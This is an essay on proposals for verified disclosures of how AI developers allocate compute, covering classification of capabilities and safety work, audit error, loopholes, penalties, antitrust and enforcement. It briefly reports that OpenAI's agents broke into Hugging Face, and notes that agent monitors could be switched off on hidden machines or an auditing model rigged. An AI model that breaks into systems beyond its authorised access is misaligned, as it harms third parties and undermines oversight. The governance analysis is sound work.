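A cap on the size of a training run does not restrict most of a developer's research. Developer A could still use its 100,000 chips to test better algorithms, generate training data and run the agents that write its research code. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that developers regularly report how much compute goes to each kind of work, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and sees these reports as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company could produce the reports.

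### From a job log to a published account

The company first enters every job in a database and measures it in GPU-hours. With 100,000 chips, A would have 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for every two weeks. For a research job, it records the owner, the code and data, and any agents or further jobs that the job started. For a customer's request, it records the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the request is used in training. It also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement. If the law firm had one, an auditor could see how much the firm used the model but not what for.

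Next, the company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Suppose A has 60,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, and does all its capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, on 12,000 of the newer ones. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, capabilities research takes 24,000 out of 140,000 units, or 17%. If each counts as three, it takes 36,000 out of 180,000, or 20%. The fairest ratio may depend on the job, because a new chip can improve more on inference than on training. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, so outsiders could at least redo the calculation. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in this kind of accounting could create loopholes in laws that depend on it. They want standards that companies can apply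 consistently across jurisdictions.

AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because chips are spare, broken or newly delivered.

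Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the resulting shares, its methods, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects it has classified as non-capabilities work, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute.

### What a cap would change

Dean and Larsen illustrate the account with made-up figures for one company. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they show how the same company might use its compute under a 20% cap.

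| Use of compute | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap covers the first two rows, so the share falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company can earn money from it. The cap would reduce A's chips working on capabilities from 66,000 to 20,000. Those 20,000 could still do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for two training runs at the limit A and B agreed on. A cap on the share of compute therefore doesn't replace a cap on single runs.

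A fixed percentage also allows more research as the company buys chips. If A's fleet grew to 3.3 times its size, 20% of it would equal 66% of the original fleet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a limit that avoids this, such as 10% of what a company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a lasting arrangement such as Plan A. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

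### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to game it. With further auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure. They don't specify in their summary whether they mean percentage points of total compute or 6% of the reported figure, and for a company that reports 20% the difference is large:

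| | 6 percentage points | 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true share | 26% | 21.2% |
| Extra chips, out of A's 100,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Time for the extra chips to do 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 months | 6.6 years |

Percentage points seem the more natural reading, since the account consists of shares of the total. On that reading, the cap would still achieve at least 87% of the planned reduction, because A's share would fall from 66% to no more than 26%. This would be less satisfactory for B, because if B kept to 20% while A used 26%, A would be devoting 30% more of its compute to capabilities than the agreement allows. With a 10% cap, the same error would give A 60% more. B could insist that A report no more than 14%, but an honest A would then lose almost a third of its allowance.

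Auditors can keep sampling error small. If one type of work used 20% of a developer's GPU-hours, an auditor who picked 1,000 GPU-hours at random from a complete log and classified each one correctly would usually estimate that share to within 2.5 percentage points. Sampling 4,000 would halve that margin. GPU-hours that are missing from the log or mislabeled are much harder to deal with.

The loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most are that a company could have its capabilities work done on compute outside the account, or classify it as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie. When chips for capabilities research are scarce, teams will look for work that the rules don't count, and managers may not ask many questions. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either of these things.

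The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, describes one loophole involving outside compute. A company could let an outside firm use the company's own model to generate and grade training data, and count the work as serving a customer. To close the loophole, the paper proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors could check the company's financial records for such purchases, though a friendly company might supply the data without an invoice.

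Idle chips need checking too, because A could secretly use the 7,000 chips it reported as idle to do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months. A power meter should reveal this fairly easily, since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. Network taps and recomputation could make the rest of the log harder to falsify, and a chip inventory could show whether any machines were missing from the log.

### Telling safety work from capabilities work

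In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' behaviour. They were working on safety and wanted systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An auditor could reasonably have called the early experiments safety research, but would have missed much of their commercial importance.

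Dean and Larsen count research towards the cap if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, but a safety team whose work also improved capabilities would have to compete for the same 20% as the people training the next model. The rule could therefore discourage responsible efforts to reduce risk, which Casper and colleagues want accounting standards to avoid.

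In August the AI Futures Project thought that a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more about its own work and most research will probably be a mixture of the two. To avoid this problem, it proposed making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. Companies would have to devote about 5% of their compute to safety research at first, little enough that misusing all of it would do no great harm, and perhaps 25% once the requirement worked.

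Safety researchers may need to experiment on the company's best models, and publishing their code could reveal how those models work. The August plan lets companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval, so somebody would still have to judge what a piece of research was for.

Dean and Larsen say the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work outside the cap. But an auditor can establish that only by predicting what the work will lead to. The published project descriptions would help with blatant cases. Suppose the company in the example hid 6 percentage points of capabilities work in its 11% of other research. A random draw of 30 projects from that category would almost certainly include some of it. If outside experts recognised such a project only one time in ten, perhaps because the company had described it blandly, they would have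 an 81% chance of spotting at least one. If the company hid only 1 percentage point, the chance would fall to 24%.

Even if every label were accurate, some safety research would still advance capabilities. In modelling its August plan, the AI Futures Project assumed that spending 25% of compute on published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities directly. At that rate, the 11% in the example would add 2.2 percentage points, so a 20% cap would work like a cap of about 22%.

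### Does every slowdown need these accounts?

Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on verified accounts of how developers use compute. Without them, a developer could do whatever an agreement forbids on compute that nobody monitors. Suppose developers A and B agree to a deployment lag, so that only models at least six months old may help with AI research. An auditor would have to check that none of A's chips use a newer model for research, that A isn't using another company's newer model instead, and that no chips are missing from the account. A rule that every agent must have a monitor has the same weakness, because A could turn the monitors off on hidden machines.

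This is a strong argument for a complete inventory of chips and some knowledge of what each one does, but a weaker one for sorting research by purpose. In the simplest of the August proposals, a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers, an auditor only has to separate customers' work from everything else. The compartmentalization test checks for frontier training regardless of a job's purpose. Larsen and Dean's milder claim seems closer to the truth. They say that limits on compute need something like these accounts and that other restrictions benefit strongly from them.

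Lifland gives a separate reason to limit research as well as training. If an agreement delays only training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods, and progress may jump when training resumes. Other countries could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. To prevent this, an agreement has to restrict experiments, many of which fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather slow AI development by blocking the internal use of new models than by capping research compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, though they might change their minds. If politics allowed, they would combine a cap with a lag before internal use, because the cap slows research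 immediately and the lag brings more benefits later. Auditors would still have a classification problem with a lag, because they would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) predicts that governments will try pacing before long, and will use a cruder method if no good one is ready. Leicht accepts that limits on compute are easy to measure and agree to, but says they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards and a limit on how fast capabilities may rise. The limit on capabilities would catch some of what the accounts miss. If A's models improved much faster than 20% of its compute could explain, auditors would know to look for a hidden project or a research breakthrough.

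The think tank IFP objects to slowing down unconditionally, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and medical breakthroughs. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only if they crossed a set threshold. Lifland's accounts could still help show whether companies had moved those resources.

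Developers have been more receptive to the general idea than one might expect, though endorsing it is easier than publishing a fortnightly account of how they use their own chips. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more compute from research to inference, though cynics note that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. Mowshowitz lists auditing and a speed limit among Amodei's principles for legislation, and reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

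### Who audits, and who pays

The August proposals list government-certified private firms, a government agency, and representatives of rival companies as possible auditors. An agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Rivals' representatives would have the strongest motive to investigate thoroughly, but also to copy what they saw. The AI Futures Project favours giving auditors extensive access inside the company, much like that of privileged employees, and mentions that METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic.

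Auditors could use AI to read the millions of log entries. Unlike a human auditor, an AI can have its memory wiped after each audit, so it needn't carry one company's secrets to the next client. But the audited company would want to know that the model couldn't send secrets out, and whoever relies on the audit would want to know that the company hadn't rigged the model to overlook problems.

Few organisations could do this work now. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verification, reports that outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, often have tight resources and limited visibility into how companies develop their models. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR investigated OpenAI after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that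 the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. The model the investigators used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

The free credits aren't evidence that METR softened its findings. But a company that supplies an auditor's tools can withhold them next time. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they check pay their fees. A model might also miss the same things that closely related models miss.

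Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors. Developers should be able to afford this. Fortnightly audits that each used $400,000 in credits would use $10.4 million a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, A's 100,000 chips cost about $1.75 billion a year, so the credits would add 0.6%. Salaries would be extra, but auditors could save money by checking some periods more thoroughly than others.

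California may end up with a list of approved verifiers under SB 813, which its legislature passed in August 2026. The bill requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models by 1 January 2028, a year after Larsen and Dean would like their cap to begin. But an organisation that tests models well might have little experience of tracing GPU-hours. Europe instead appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan.

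### What a false report could cost

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the accounts in a form that makes misreporting risky. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

A single $1 million fine is small beside what a developer could gain by diverting chips to capabilities research. At $2 per GPU-hour, 6,000 extra chips cost about $105 million a year to run, and a developer would divert them only if it expected the research to be worth the trouble. If it kept the results after being caught, the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Damage to its reputation might, particularly if customers or investors had relied on its disclosure.

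Dean and Larsen would therefore move the disclosures into financial reports as soon as possible, or into a law with much stronger penalties. Executives of companies listed in the US have to certify their financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive facing such penalties would order thorough internal checks. These might also uncover a conspiracy unknown to the leadership.

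Liability works best against deliberate lies, but the loopholes that Dean and Larsen fear most don't require lying. A company could honestly publish a wrong number because its teams had given their projects convenient labels. The explicit statements matter here because an executive who has to sign one saying that the company did no capabilities research on outside compute has a reason to find out whether it is true.

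Whistleblowers could make it riskier for developers to lie or to stay conveniently ignorant. The August proposals suggest that interviews with staff and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how much compute a developer used to serve customers, if the government also imposed harsh penalties. Auditors inside the company would still be better.

### Whether rivals may agree on a limit

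If A and B agreed to use no more than 20% of their compute for capabilities, they might break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors simply agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

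A and B could reply that their agreement would increase output, because far more of their compute would serve customers. A court might answer that customers also benefit from competition to build better models, which the agreement restricts. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts limits on output among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation between AI companies. Felstead also notes that fear of an investigation could keep companies from making an agreement even if it would be legal. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead recommends such guidance and new legislation, including safe harbours for specified kinds of cooperation.

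A government cap would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of agreeing with each other. A company can also limit itself without consulting anyone. Larsen and Dean hope that verified accounts would encourage this, because competitors could believe a company that said it was slowing down. A company's announcement that it will cap its research if a competitor does the same comes closer to an agreement, and lawyers would want to review it first.

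Sharing the accounts could itself create legal problems, because competition law also restricts the exchange of commercially sensitive information. B could learn from a fortnightly report that A was losing customers or preparing a large training run. The auditor could reveal less by confirming only that A was below the cap. Lifland would like the full figures to be public but considers verification more important.

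### After a failed check

Suppose the auditor finds that A used 26% of its compute for capabilities instead of 20%. The auditor can publish the discrepancy, but someone else has to act on it. Under a law, that would be a regulator or a court. Under a voluntary arrangement, B could drop its own limit, which would punish A but also restart the race that both wanted to avoid.

Fortnightly reports let the parties respond to a breach before it does much damage. If A went back to using 66% of its chips for capabilities, the extra 46,000 chips would do about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, less than a quarter of a run at the cap. With annual reports, A could use 26 times as much extra compute before it had to report.

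A more serious objection is that the people in charge can explain the evidence away. The auditor may report 26%, and an official who wants A to stay ahead of foreign rivals can call the extra 6 percentage points a measurement error. Plan A includes scenarios with failures of this kind, in which the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies or leaders underestimate the risk. Better sensors wouldn't prevent these failures, because nobody in the scenarios lacks information.

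Westover makes a similar argument against relying on safety cases, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. There is no established method for judging such arguments when a model is capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that, under strong pressure to continue, auditors will give dangerous work a "stamp of approval". A limit on compute leaves them less room to do this. The AI Futures Project also thinks corruption is easier to catch when a rule concerns how a company uses its compute than when it rests on an assessor's opinion. That is probably right for unreported chips, but less so for a research project that could plausibly be given either label.

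The parties can leave less room for excuses by agreeing in advance how to respond to a violation. They could agree on the margin of error and give A two weeks to explain any discrepancy. After that, the auditor would count any hours still in dispute as capabilities research, and A would have to make up for the excess in the next period. If it had used 26% in one fortnight, it could use only 14% in the next. A second violation within a year could lead to a fine based on the value of the compute, and B would be free to exceed its own limit by the same amount. An official could still refuse to enforce these rules, but would have to do so openly, with the auditor's figures already published.
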